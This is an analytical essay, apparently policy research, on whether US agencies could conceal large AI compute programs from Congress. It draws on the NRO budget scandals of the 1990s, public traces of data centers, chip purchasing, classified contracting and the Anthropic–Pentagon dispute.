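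In November 1994 a joint review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress, but it found that the NRO had failed to follow the intelligence community's budgeting guidelines, under which the headquarters should have appeared as a new initiative. The reviewers judged the construction cost of $153 per square foot to be reasonable. They also found that the building had room for at least 500 more people, and perhaps 1,000. Because the Defense Department and the CIA jointly supervised the NRO, the reviewers were criticizing their own side when they faulted its budgeting, which makes that finding more credible than the one on intent.

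### What the Senate required

DeConcini and Warner proposed their remedy on the Senate floor two days after the hearing. The U.S. Senate's *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (1994) withheld $50 million from the NRO's "Miscellaneous Support" account until the executive branch finished its review and gave the results to the intelligence committees. It capped total spending on the headquarters at $310 million, including land, furniture, computers and parking, unless Congress specifically provided more. It also required the agency to follow the Defense Department's normal rules for buying property and contracting for construction. The president could exempt a particular purchase on national security grounds but had to report the exemption to the committees within 30 days.

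Congress also required that any intelligence agency's construction project costing more than $750,000 appear as a separate item in the president's budget. It has since raised the threshold to several million dollars, but a data center that an agency built for itself would cost many times that. Renting space in a company's data center, however, might not count as construction under the rule.

### How unspent money builds up

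The NRO's next scandal came from forward funding, a normal way of paying for long projects in which managers ask for some money a few months before they need it. Congress often passes its spending bills late, and a satellite contractor without money in October might have to send engineers home. A small reserve is therefore sensible, but it becomes a problem when contractors bill more slowly than planned and the agency keeps asking for the full amount.

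Take an invented satellite program that receives $500 million a year for four years.

| Year | Congress provides | Contractor bills | Left over so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $500 million | $400 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $500 million | $500 million | $300 million |
| 4 | $500 million | $500 million | $300 million |

Congress has provided $2 billion and the contractor has billed $1.7 billion. The $300 million gap opened in the first two years, when the contractor was still hiring factory workers and parts were late. Spending matched the budget exactly in the last two years, so those years' figures would not make an aide suspicious, but the $300 million remains unspent. Ten such programs would have $3 billion unspent.

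If the program asks for another $500 million in year 5, it could pay for the first seven months with money it already has. An aide cannot learn this from the new request alone and has to ask how much is left from earlier years. The manager has little reason to volunteer the answer, because Congress would probably cut the next request by that amount.

All of this can be legal, because agencies have several years to spend research and procurement money. But the money belongs to a particular account, and often to a particular contract, which limits how it can be used. A manager could use it most easily to enlarge a program that Congress already knew about, for instance by ordering more work from the same contractor. It would therefore be easier to use unspent money to hide a program's size than to hide its existence.

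A government AI program could build up such a reserve unintentionally. If chips arrived a year late, or the power company took longer than expected to connect a site, the contractors would bill less than planned while the yearly appropriations continued. The program's managers could later order thousands of extra chips without asking for more money.

### From $1 billion to $3.8 billion

After the headquarters affair, congressional staff examined the NRO's accounts more closely. In September 1995 *The Washington Post*, citing sources in Congress, reported that the agency had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds without telling its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA. Some estimates at the time reached $1.7 billion. On 30 January 1996 *The New York Times* reported that the total was more than $2 billion. By then the executive branch was doing most of the counting. In May, John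 Nelson, whom the agency had brought in to repair its finances, described "a fundamental financial meltdown", and press reports put the total at about $4 billion. Later accounts generally give about $3.8 billion.

The estimates kept rising partly because the NRO could not add up its own balances. Each of the three old programs had brought its own bookkeeping into the merged agency. Keith Hall, a former Senate budget aide who accompanied Harris to meetings with the committees, said Harris had been working from inadequate information because there was no single accounting system. This helps to excuse Harris, but it also means that even an honest official would probably have given legislators the wrong total if they had asked for it in 1994.

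The executive branch's inquiry found nothing illegal. Congress had appropriated the money, it was still in government accounts, and no one had stolen any of it. But the agency had asked for new money every year while it held billions it did not yet need, and the committees had approved those requests without knowing about the unspent money.

John Deutch, who had testified about the headquarters as deputy secretary of defense, was by then director of central intelligence. In February 1996 he removed both Harris and Hill, and Hall became acting director of the NRO. Harris had run the agency for less than two years, and most of the unspent balance predated him. Hill had worked in the government for more than 40 years and had told senators at the 1994 hearing that the committees' trust was paramount.

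Congress cut the agency's 1996 budget so that managers would have to use the reserve. To help pay for American peacekeeping troops in Bosnia, it also passed a law in April 1996 that rescinded, or cancelled, about $820 million it had already given the agency. The law listed the sums under Air Force accounts and did not name the NRO, so a member who read only the public text could not have told which agency the money came from.

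The agency reformed its finances over the next few years. In October 1995 Harris created one office to handle all budgets and dealings with Congress, and Hall later set up one contracts office and one financial system. President Clinton wrote to Congress in April 1996 that the government would improve intelligence budgeting and reduce the NRO's reserves. By December 2014, according to Moreno, the agency had received six clean audits in a row, which no other intelligence agency had managed. The Defense Department as a whole failed each of its first eight audits, from 2018 to 2025.

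### The sums then and now

The NRO's budget was secret in the mid-1990s, but outsiders estimated it at about $6 billion a year. The headquarters cost about 5 percent of one year's budget. Spread over the five budgets from 1991 to 1995, that is roughly $60 million a year, or 1 percent. The unspent money came to $3.8 billion, more than 60 percent of a year's budget. That equals 14 percent of the $26.6 billion that all US intelligence cost in 1997, when the government first disclosed the total.

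Inflation has roughly doubled these amounts. The headquarters would cost about $700 million in 2026 prices, close to the lower estimate for a training run the size of Grok 3's. The reserve would be worth about $8 billion, more than the $6 billion price of the chips for such a run. The NRO case is therefore good evidence that an agency could spend the price of one training run, or hold enough money to buy the chips, without the committees knowing the amount. The committees did know about the NRO's existence, purpose and buildings.

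Legislators might find an AI purchase harder to spot than a headquarters. Moreno quotes Glickman as explaining that the uproar arose because people can relate to a building but find it "much tougher to relate to an obscure satellite system". Senators understood private offices and parking garages, and several compared the space per person with their own staff's cramped rooms. Few would have a similar sense of how many chips an agency needs. The audit also came more than three years after the land purchase, whereas a large training run can finish in about 100 days.

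The case is less informative about officials who are determined to deceive. The NRO answered the auditors' questions, and the auditors had a figure within weeks of turning to the project. The case doesn't show what would have happened if Marsh had given them a false chart. It also can't show how often concealment succeeds, because there would be no hearing about a building of the same price that another agency had successfully hidden.

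The headquarters case is even weaker evidence for sums a hundred times larger. A hundred headquarters would have cost $31 billion, about five times the NRO's yearly budget. A one-gigawatt AI data center, with its price spread over three years, would cost about as much each year as the whole agency did in the mid-1990s, after adjusting for inflation. That is too much to fit in a support line for travel and vehicles. At that scale, the NRO itself is the better comparison. While its existence was secret, most members of Congress voted on its money without seeing its name, but the committees that wrote its budget knew about it.

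## Electricity, land and construction that outsiders can see

The Senate aide Art Grant realized how big the NRO's new headquarters was when he drove past it. An AI site that draws a gigawatt is harder to miss than the four office towers he saw. County clerks, utilities, state regulators and satellite companies record its construction, and few of them are obliged to keep it secret for the federal government.

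Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the best-documented examples. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, began clearing land there in February 2025. By June 2026 the site had about 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment, not counting cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

### What a site leaves on record

The buyer needs land first. A county clerk records the deed, and a zoning board usually holds a hearing before anyone builds. Neighbors may not recognize the buyer's name, but many will object to the building whoever owns it, and they can call their representative. In a poll by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, a shift of more than 40 points in a year.

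The developer then requests power from the utility, which works out with the regional grid operator whether their lines can carry the load. State regulators usually have to approve new lines. The process is slow, and Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports that utilities typically take four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection to the grid. Regulators' public files may identify the customer only by a code name, but the amount of power is harder to leave out because other customers could end up paying for the lines. Governors often help negotiate tax breaks for large employers, so they may hear of the project before the regulators do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that at xAI's first Memphis site, the city's utility marked up a satellite picture to show residents where two substations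 were and how much power each would carry.

State environmental agencies issue air permits for gas turbines and for the diesel generators that nearly every data center keeps as backup. The applications are often the most informative public documents about a site, giving its address, owner, blueprints and the size of each generator. Residents can compare them with what they see. Regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines at the first Memphis site, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

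A developer also has to order transformers and turbines early, because American-made grid components have a lead time of about three years, according to Anthropic. The manufacturers know the buyer, or at least the buyer's agent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that investigators could use suppliers' public statements and private records to find undeclared data centers. Members of Congress are least likely to hear about a project at this stage, unless a company in their district loses its place in a manufacturer's queue to an unnamed customer.

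Construction is visible from orbit. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free pictures at ten meters per pixel, enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Sharper commercial pictures show foundations, steel, roofs and cooling equipment, and for a few weeks the foundations can show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure of its Ajman data center was complete. A satellite picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

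Running chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The image had a resolution of 3.5 meters and showed the site's cooling systems and substations at work. Analysts can use such images to tell whether a finished building is in use.

Complaints about data centers already reach Congress by these routes. At the House Oversight Committee hearing *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida described Oregon county commissioners facing "an army of top-shelf lawyers" over an Amazon tax deal, a 15-year tax exemption for a Microsoft site in Ohio that was expected to create 30 jobs, and smoke from backup generators. Two members from outside the subcommittee, one from Virginia and one from North Dakota, came to question the witnesses. A secret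 site would probably come to a member's attention the same way, through a complaint about noise or electricity bills.

### How analysts measured Colossus 2

Outsiders estimate a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, an analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and looks up how much heat comparable products remove. The analyst then divides the total by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting to get the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

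Outsiders had more information about Colossus 2 because SpaceX had published the site's chip counts and server power in an investor filing.

| Date | What analysts saw | Server power in the filing, total so far | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | – | 0 |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW | – | – |
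| 19 October 2025 | Gas turbines that look connected | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array of large condensers running, second half built | 430 MW | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, generation for about 900 MW | 830 MW | 946 MW |
| 25 February 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | – | 1,531 MW |

In the three rows with both figures, the estimate is the filing's number multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's standard allowance for network and other equipment. The figure of 946 megawatts is therefore based on the company's filing. The pictures were a good check on it, since the cooling estimate was 10 percent lower and the generation estimate 5 percent lower.

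The operator of a secret site would not publish a filing, so an analyst would have only the pictures and perhaps some permits. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, that range is about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. In the cases that could be checked against other evidence, the cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Analysts once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook its condensers for cooling towers.

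Estimating a site's computing power is even harder, because the analysts usually infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases. If they didn't know who owned the site, they would have to guess the chip type.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, saw neither a substation nor turbines beside Colossus 2 and traced its electricity to Southaven, Mississippi. xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant there, six miles away, in July 2025, and state regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

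Outsiders found the plant easily but reached different turbine counts. When civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, they believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added some between the counts. Permit records also had gaps. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, found neither of two xAI parcels in the local building-permit system but found a state air permit for 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

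Images can also cast doubt on an owner's claims about a site. In January 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI published an image suggesting that it had cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. An agency that told a committee that a large site was small would risk the same embarrassment.

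### How small a site can be and still show up

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who study how to verify international AI agreements, estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that an undisguised data center can be reliably detected down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. The building could cover only 2,000 square meters, and large cooling equipment looks odd on something that small. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. At 0.1 megawatts, everything fits in a 12-meter container.

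The 10-megawatt figure depends on one test of a program that classifies satellite pictures. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. That result doesn't measure the probability of finding a hidden site, because judging a picture of one place is much easier than searching a country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. It gives prices from about $15 per square kilometer, so one pass over the 8 million square kilometers of the contiguous United States would cost at least about $120 million. Searchers do far better with a tip. After Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they quickly recognized the buildings.

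Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also acknowledge that concealment is little studied and that intelligence agencies may see more than published research suggests. A training run the size of Grok 3's would take about four and a half months at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and more than three and a half years at one with 10,000, by which time the model would be far behind.

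Better chips will slowly change this calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per watt at about 1.6 times a year. The Grok 3-sized run would draw about 190 megawatts on H100s, including cooling. At that rate of improvement, chips a little more than six years newer could do the same run on 10 megawatts. By then it would no longer be a frontier run, but the resulting model might still be useful to an intelligence agency.

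A steady electrical load of 100 megawatts shows that something large is running, but doesn't identify it. Computers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines. The Energy Information Administration identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

Methods for detecting tunnels may not be able to distinguish a data center from other underground construction, but the data center must still release its heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. They found that power and cooling were manageable and that the heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle was repairs. When Meta trained a Llama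 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often fix such faults by hand. Laying the power cable would also require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, most of which broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues judged underground or disguised industrial sites more likely than undersea ones.

Most of this research assumes that one government is searching another's territory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, but those agencies report to the president, who would be keeping the secret. Congress would have to rely on commercial imagery and public records, though a committee can also subpoena a utility, which no foreign inspector can do. China's satellites photograph the United States too, so officials would have trouble arguing that they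 must hide a gigawatt site's existence from legislators to keep it from Beijing.

### Federal land and permit exemptions

The most obvious place for a secret site is land the government already owns. The government would have no purchase to record, and Anthropic points out that building on Defense or Energy Department land avoids state and local zoning. Transmission lines that cross only federal land also need no state or local approval. Anthropic wanted these exemptions for speed, but they also remove many of the hearings at which neighbors and reporters would learn about a project. In July 2025 the Energy Department publicly named four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, as locations for AI data centers.

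The main drawback of using a federal site is that few have a gigawatt of power nearby, and a new line usually has to cross somebody else's land. Federal environmental review still applies, although agencies can withhold the classified parts. Congress normally has to authorize a new building on a base, and the Pentagon generally has to notify the armed services committees before it leases out valuable land. Satellites can still see construction behind a site's fences.

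One example is the NSA's data center at Camp Williams, a National Guard base in Utah. Congress funded it through public military construction bills, and the agency broke ground in January 2011. The center could draw 65 megawatts. When *The Salt Lake Tribune* asked the neighboring city of Bluffdale how much water the center used, the NSA objected that outsiders could use the answer to work out the center's computing power. Utah's records committee ordered the city to release the figures in 2014. By then local residents knew about the center and could estimate its size, but not what the NSA was doing with the data inside.

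Exemptions from permits tend to leave a record. Under the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt a federal agency's equipment from many requirements for a year at a time if that is in the country's "paramount interest". The president must report these exemptions to Congress every January, with reasons, and cannot waive the national standards for new equipment such as turbines. According to Anthropic, the Endangered Species Act has a national security exemption, but the laws on clean water and historic sites may have none that clearly fits an AI project. In 1995, after workers sued over hazardous waste at the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, President Clinton exempted the site from disclosing information about the waste, but his published order confirmed that the Air Force operated there.

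### Private power and scattered sites

A program that generates its own electricity doesn't need a utility's permission and may not appear in the utility's forecasts, but it has to buy the equipment and fuel. xAI built its own substations at the first Memphis site for $24 million each and finished in 97 days. The utility would have taken 12 to 18 months. A gigawatt of gas generation burns around 200 million cubic feet a day, roughly what a million homes use, so the site needs a large pipeline. Gas turbines are also noisy, need air permits and show up in aerial photographs. At Southaven, private power drew more attention to xAI than a grid connection probably would have.

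Nuclear reactors have no exhaust and need no pipeline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a government could power 100,000 H100s covertly. A gigawatt site would need several such reactors. The government would have to divert them from ships that Congress has already paid for, and the armed services committees follow shipbuilding closely.

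An agency could also spread the chips over many ordinary buildings. A gigawatt divided into 10-megawatt sites would need 100 leases, 100 power connections and 100 sets of guards. Each building could pass for an ordinary data center, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. But the chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so splitting them over long distances slows the run or requires expensive links. An agency could much more easily scatter the computers that run a finished model for its analysts' daily use, since each copy of the model can work alone.

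Private trackers would probably miss many of these smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. A year earlier, according to 404 Media, it had covered about 15 percent. Some gaps are geographic or due to local rules that keep building records private. Others are due to building design, as with Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

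### Company names and silent tenants

The simplest way to hide a government site would be to use an unfamiliar company name. Commercial developers routinely buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Meta has used a company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found non-disclosure agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined. A county official who receives an inquiry from an unknown company about 500 acres and 800 megawatts therefore has no reason to suspect the government.

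A shell company costs almost nothing to form, but it hides only the site's owner. Cleanview found more than 500 planned sites, whatever names were on the paperwork. A shell also becomes less convincing over time, because Meta and Amazon eventually announce their sites and hire local staff under their own names. Reporters and competitors would keep asking about a gigawatt site that nobody claimed.

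A site that a well-known company openly owns attracts no such questions, and outsiders rarely know who is using the chips inside. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power, but its *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user only with the note "speculative". Anthropic started using some of the computing at Colossus 2 in June 2026, and outsiders learned of it from the companies' announcements and the SpaceX filing. Satellite pictures from that month show cooling equipment and a half-finished roof, and they would have looked the same if the new tenant had been the NSA.

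## Buying chips and working through existing companies

A secret program in another company's data center could buy its own chips or use the ones already there. Nvidia sells most of the chips that train frontier AI, so a large purchase would go through Nvidia, which knows its biggest customers well. A legislator would find it much harder to connect the government with chips that are already part of another company's business.

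### How many chips a gigawatt supports

The number of chips a site can run is its total power divided by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of networking, cooling and other equipment. For a site with Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates that need at 2.5 times the chip's rated power. Nvidia rates the chip in those servers at up to 1,200 watts, so each one needs about 3,000 watts, and a gigawatt supports about 333,000 chips.

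Other chips and other ways of counting give different answers.

| Chip and what the count includes | Watts per chip | Chips per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100, servers plus a tenth for cooling and overhead | 1,400 | about 700,000 |
| GB300, racks only | 1,875 | 533,000 |
| Rubin, Nvidia's planning figure for a whole site | 2,500 | 400,000 |
| GB200, whole site | 3,000 | 333,000 |

The GB300 and Rubin rows use figures from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026), which gives 135 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB300 chips and 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site. Nvidia's Rubin figure is probably optimistic, because it relies on software that moves unused power between racks and lets operators install more chips than the site could run at full power. A site built today would therefore hold between 300,000 and 400,000 chips per gigawatt.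 That is about half the number of H100s that a gigawatt could run, but each newer chip does several times as much work.

### Who would notice a $29.5 billion order

Nvidia reported $89 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for its AI Arsenal is about a third of that.

Part of the money is for buildings. If computing hardware took about two-thirds, as in Epoch AI's cost estimate, the Pentagon would spend about $20 billion on it. A rack of 72 Rubin chips costs an estimated $5 million to $7.8 million, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The Pentagon could therefore buy 2,600 to 4,000 racks, or roughly 190,000 to 290,000 chips, which would need 460 to 720 megawatts.

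Nvidia expected to earn the same amount, $20 billion, from all its Vera Rubin systems in the following quarter, as that article's title indicates. Every major cloud company had already ordered some. An order of that size for quick delivery would delay deliveries to other buyers, and they would ask Nvidia why. Spread over two years, the order would be less than 3 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales at the July rate, and few customers would be affected.

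In either case, Nvidia's sales and finance staff would know about the order, as would the company that assembled the servers, such as Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and the shipping firm that delivered them. Factories earlier in the supply chain would know much less. Nvidia's suppliers operate more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*, and a memory plant in South Korea fills Nvidia's orders without learning who will use the finished rack.

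Investors might notice a large order, because US accounting rules require a public company to disclose when one customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, though not to name the customer. A $20 billion order delivered in one quarter would exceed that share of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. But if the agency bought through Dell, Nvidia's direct customer would be Dell, which already buys so much that the order might not stand out.

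A smaller program could avoid most of this. The $6 billion of chips for a Grok 3-sized run equals about six days of Nvidia's July-quarter sales. Microsoft or Amazon could add that to its own purchases without surprising anyone at Nvidia. Installation is also getting faster. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a preassembled system that the company says can cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. That would give outside technicians and delivery drivers less time to question who owns the equipment.

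### A program inside an existing company

The best way to hide a training run would be to put it inside a company that already has chips, guarded sites, utility contracts and engineers who work on confidential models. The company would not need to order unusual equipment or clear land.

A Grok 3-sized run needs about 134,000 H100s for 100 days, less than a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have in 2026. Managers could schedule such a run as another internal experiment. Renting the chips would not look unusual either, since OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Cloud company employees are used to running large jobs for customers whose work they cannot see.

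The arrangement would also weaken most of the checks on the program's size. Utility bills, satellite images and chip orders would show only the company's total. The secret work might be 5 or 10 percent of that total, too little for an outside analyst to detect.

### How classified contracting works

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. It cannot apply by itself and must be sponsored for a particular job by an agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's owners, looks for foreign influence and clears its senior managers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).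 Directors who don't need access can stay uncleared if a board resolution excludes them from the classified work.

The agency then signs a contract. For Pentagon work, it attaches a security form, the DD 254, that lists what the company must protect and where employees may handle it. Sometimes the whole contract is classified. More often the contract is unclassified and the description of the work is classified, so an accountant can process invoices without knowing what the agency bought.

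The program then receives a code name or an unclassified nickname for badges, calendars and bills. If the government denies or will not confirm that the program exists, employees may also get a cover story, such as a contract to upgrade data storage. Rockwell gave the NRO similar cover by buying land in its own name, but an AI company would not need to buy land. For the most restricted Pentagon programs, the secretary of defense can approve a "carve-out", which transfers inspections from the usual security agency to the program's own security office.

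Most large contractors hire subcontractors. The lead company passes the security rules down to each subcontractor that will see secrets and tells the rest as little as possible. A firm that services the cooling pumps may know the building's address and heat output but believe that the cloud company is the customer.

Outsiders who look for the contract will usually start with USAspending, the government's public spending database, or the procurement database that supplies much of its data. Agencies do not report classified contracts to either database, but they report unclassified contracts for secret work, often with a description such as "engineering services". The Pentagon's entries appear after a 90-day delay. Agencies can also skip the usual advance notice to bidders if publishing it would reveal a secret.

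Buying AI through resellers creates another gap in oversight. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform built by the data company Palantir, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. A legislator's aide who searched a contract database for "Anthropic" could have missed both.

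None of these steps cancels the agency's duty to notify the oversight committees. Contract secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the notice was complete.

### What the companies already do for the government

Cloud companies have hosted secret work for more than a decade. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies. The business has grown since, and AI companies have joined it.

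| Date | Agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CIA cloud, Amazon | $600 million |
| November 2020 | Successor to the CIA cloud, five companies | Reportedly tens of billions over 15 years |
| 2021, re-awarded 2022 | NSA cloud, Amazon | Up to $10 billion |
| December 2022 | Pentagon cloud at all secrecy levels, four companies | Up to $9 billion |
| June and July 2025 | Pentagon AI agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Up to $200 million each |
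| May 2026 | Pentagon agreements for AI on classified networks, eight companies | – |

Most of these values are ceilings, and agencies may spend far less. The eight companies in the last row are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's secret networks "for lawful operational use".

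In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and less restricted regions. Amazon would own the buildings and recover the cost through usage fees, so Congress would never vote on the purchase and would see only the agencies' cloud bills. The announcement made the project's existence and size public, but not the work customers would do there.

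### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude was the first AI system on the military's classified network, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

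On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Hegseth had earlier threatened to compel the company to supply its services without the restrictions.

The courts have split. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that Hegseth had violated one of the two laws. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require malicious intent and that it was reasonable to worry that a model might refuse a task during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports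 that the dissenting judge thought the law did require such intent. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The lawsuits put much more about secret AI on the public record than any budget document has. Legislators can now read which uses the contract allowed, when the vetting ended and what the two sides offered in private emails. These details became public because a supplier refused a demand and could afford to sue, whereas a company that agreed to everything would have left no such record.

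Anthropic could not have told legislators how the Pentagon used Claude, because it could not see that use directly. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company could not read the scores. The court found that Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" its usage policy by technical means. A committee could subpoena every Anthropic executive and still learn only what the contract permitted. It would have to ask the Pentagon about the purpose and results of the use.

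The government's response may also make other companies less willing to object. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that the ruling would let an administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon had signed with eight other firms within about two months of the designation.

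### A frontier model for a small appropriation

Suppose an agency wants to run a company's finished model on its own secret data. It rents 1,000 H100 chips around the clock, enough to run about 125 copies of a model that fits on one eight-chip server. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $17.5 million a year. The agency also pays about $32 million to train the model further on intercepted messages, using 5 percent as much computing as a Grok 3-sized run. The total is about $50 million. If secure buildings and cleared technicians tripled the price, the agency would pay about $150 million.

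The agency's bill would be 3 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and about 0.1 percent of the intelligence budgets requested for 2027. The agency would still have a model close to the frontier, because investors and commercial customers would have paid the rest of the cost.

The real agreements look much the same. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending about 400 times that on computing. The Pentagon was paying for access and adaptation, so the price was almost no guide to what the model could do.

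Capability can also rise while the appropriation stays the same. If a company replaces its model with a better one under the same contract, analysts may gain abilities that nobody had when Congress approved the money. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has advanced cyber capabilities, came out after the 2025 agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that officials were still discussing the model's use in sensitive settings, despite the ban.

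The government can get access to some frontier models at almost no cost. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Officials test the models against classified benchmarks, which most legislators will not see. The order creates no licensing requirement.

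An agency that buys cheap access to a commercial model can hide what it does with the model and what results it gets more easily than it can hide the model's existence. Members can read about the model in the newspaper and try it themselves. If a company trained a model more capable than anything it sold and gave it only to the government, that would be a much bigger secret, but someone would have to cover the full cost, including $640 million to $1.5 billion for the final training run alone. The agency might pay through a contract that the committees could find, or the company might pay and explain to its board why it wasn't selling the model.

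### Who inside and around a company might object

A company's board is the first obstacle, though not a reliable one. Directors approve major investments and would ask why the company was buying $6 billion of chips that brought in no revenue. But they might never hear of a training run on chips the company already owned, and directors without clearances could be barred from the details. A president can also pressure a board. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November during a scandal over his ties to a former executive of one of its customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the company reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly.

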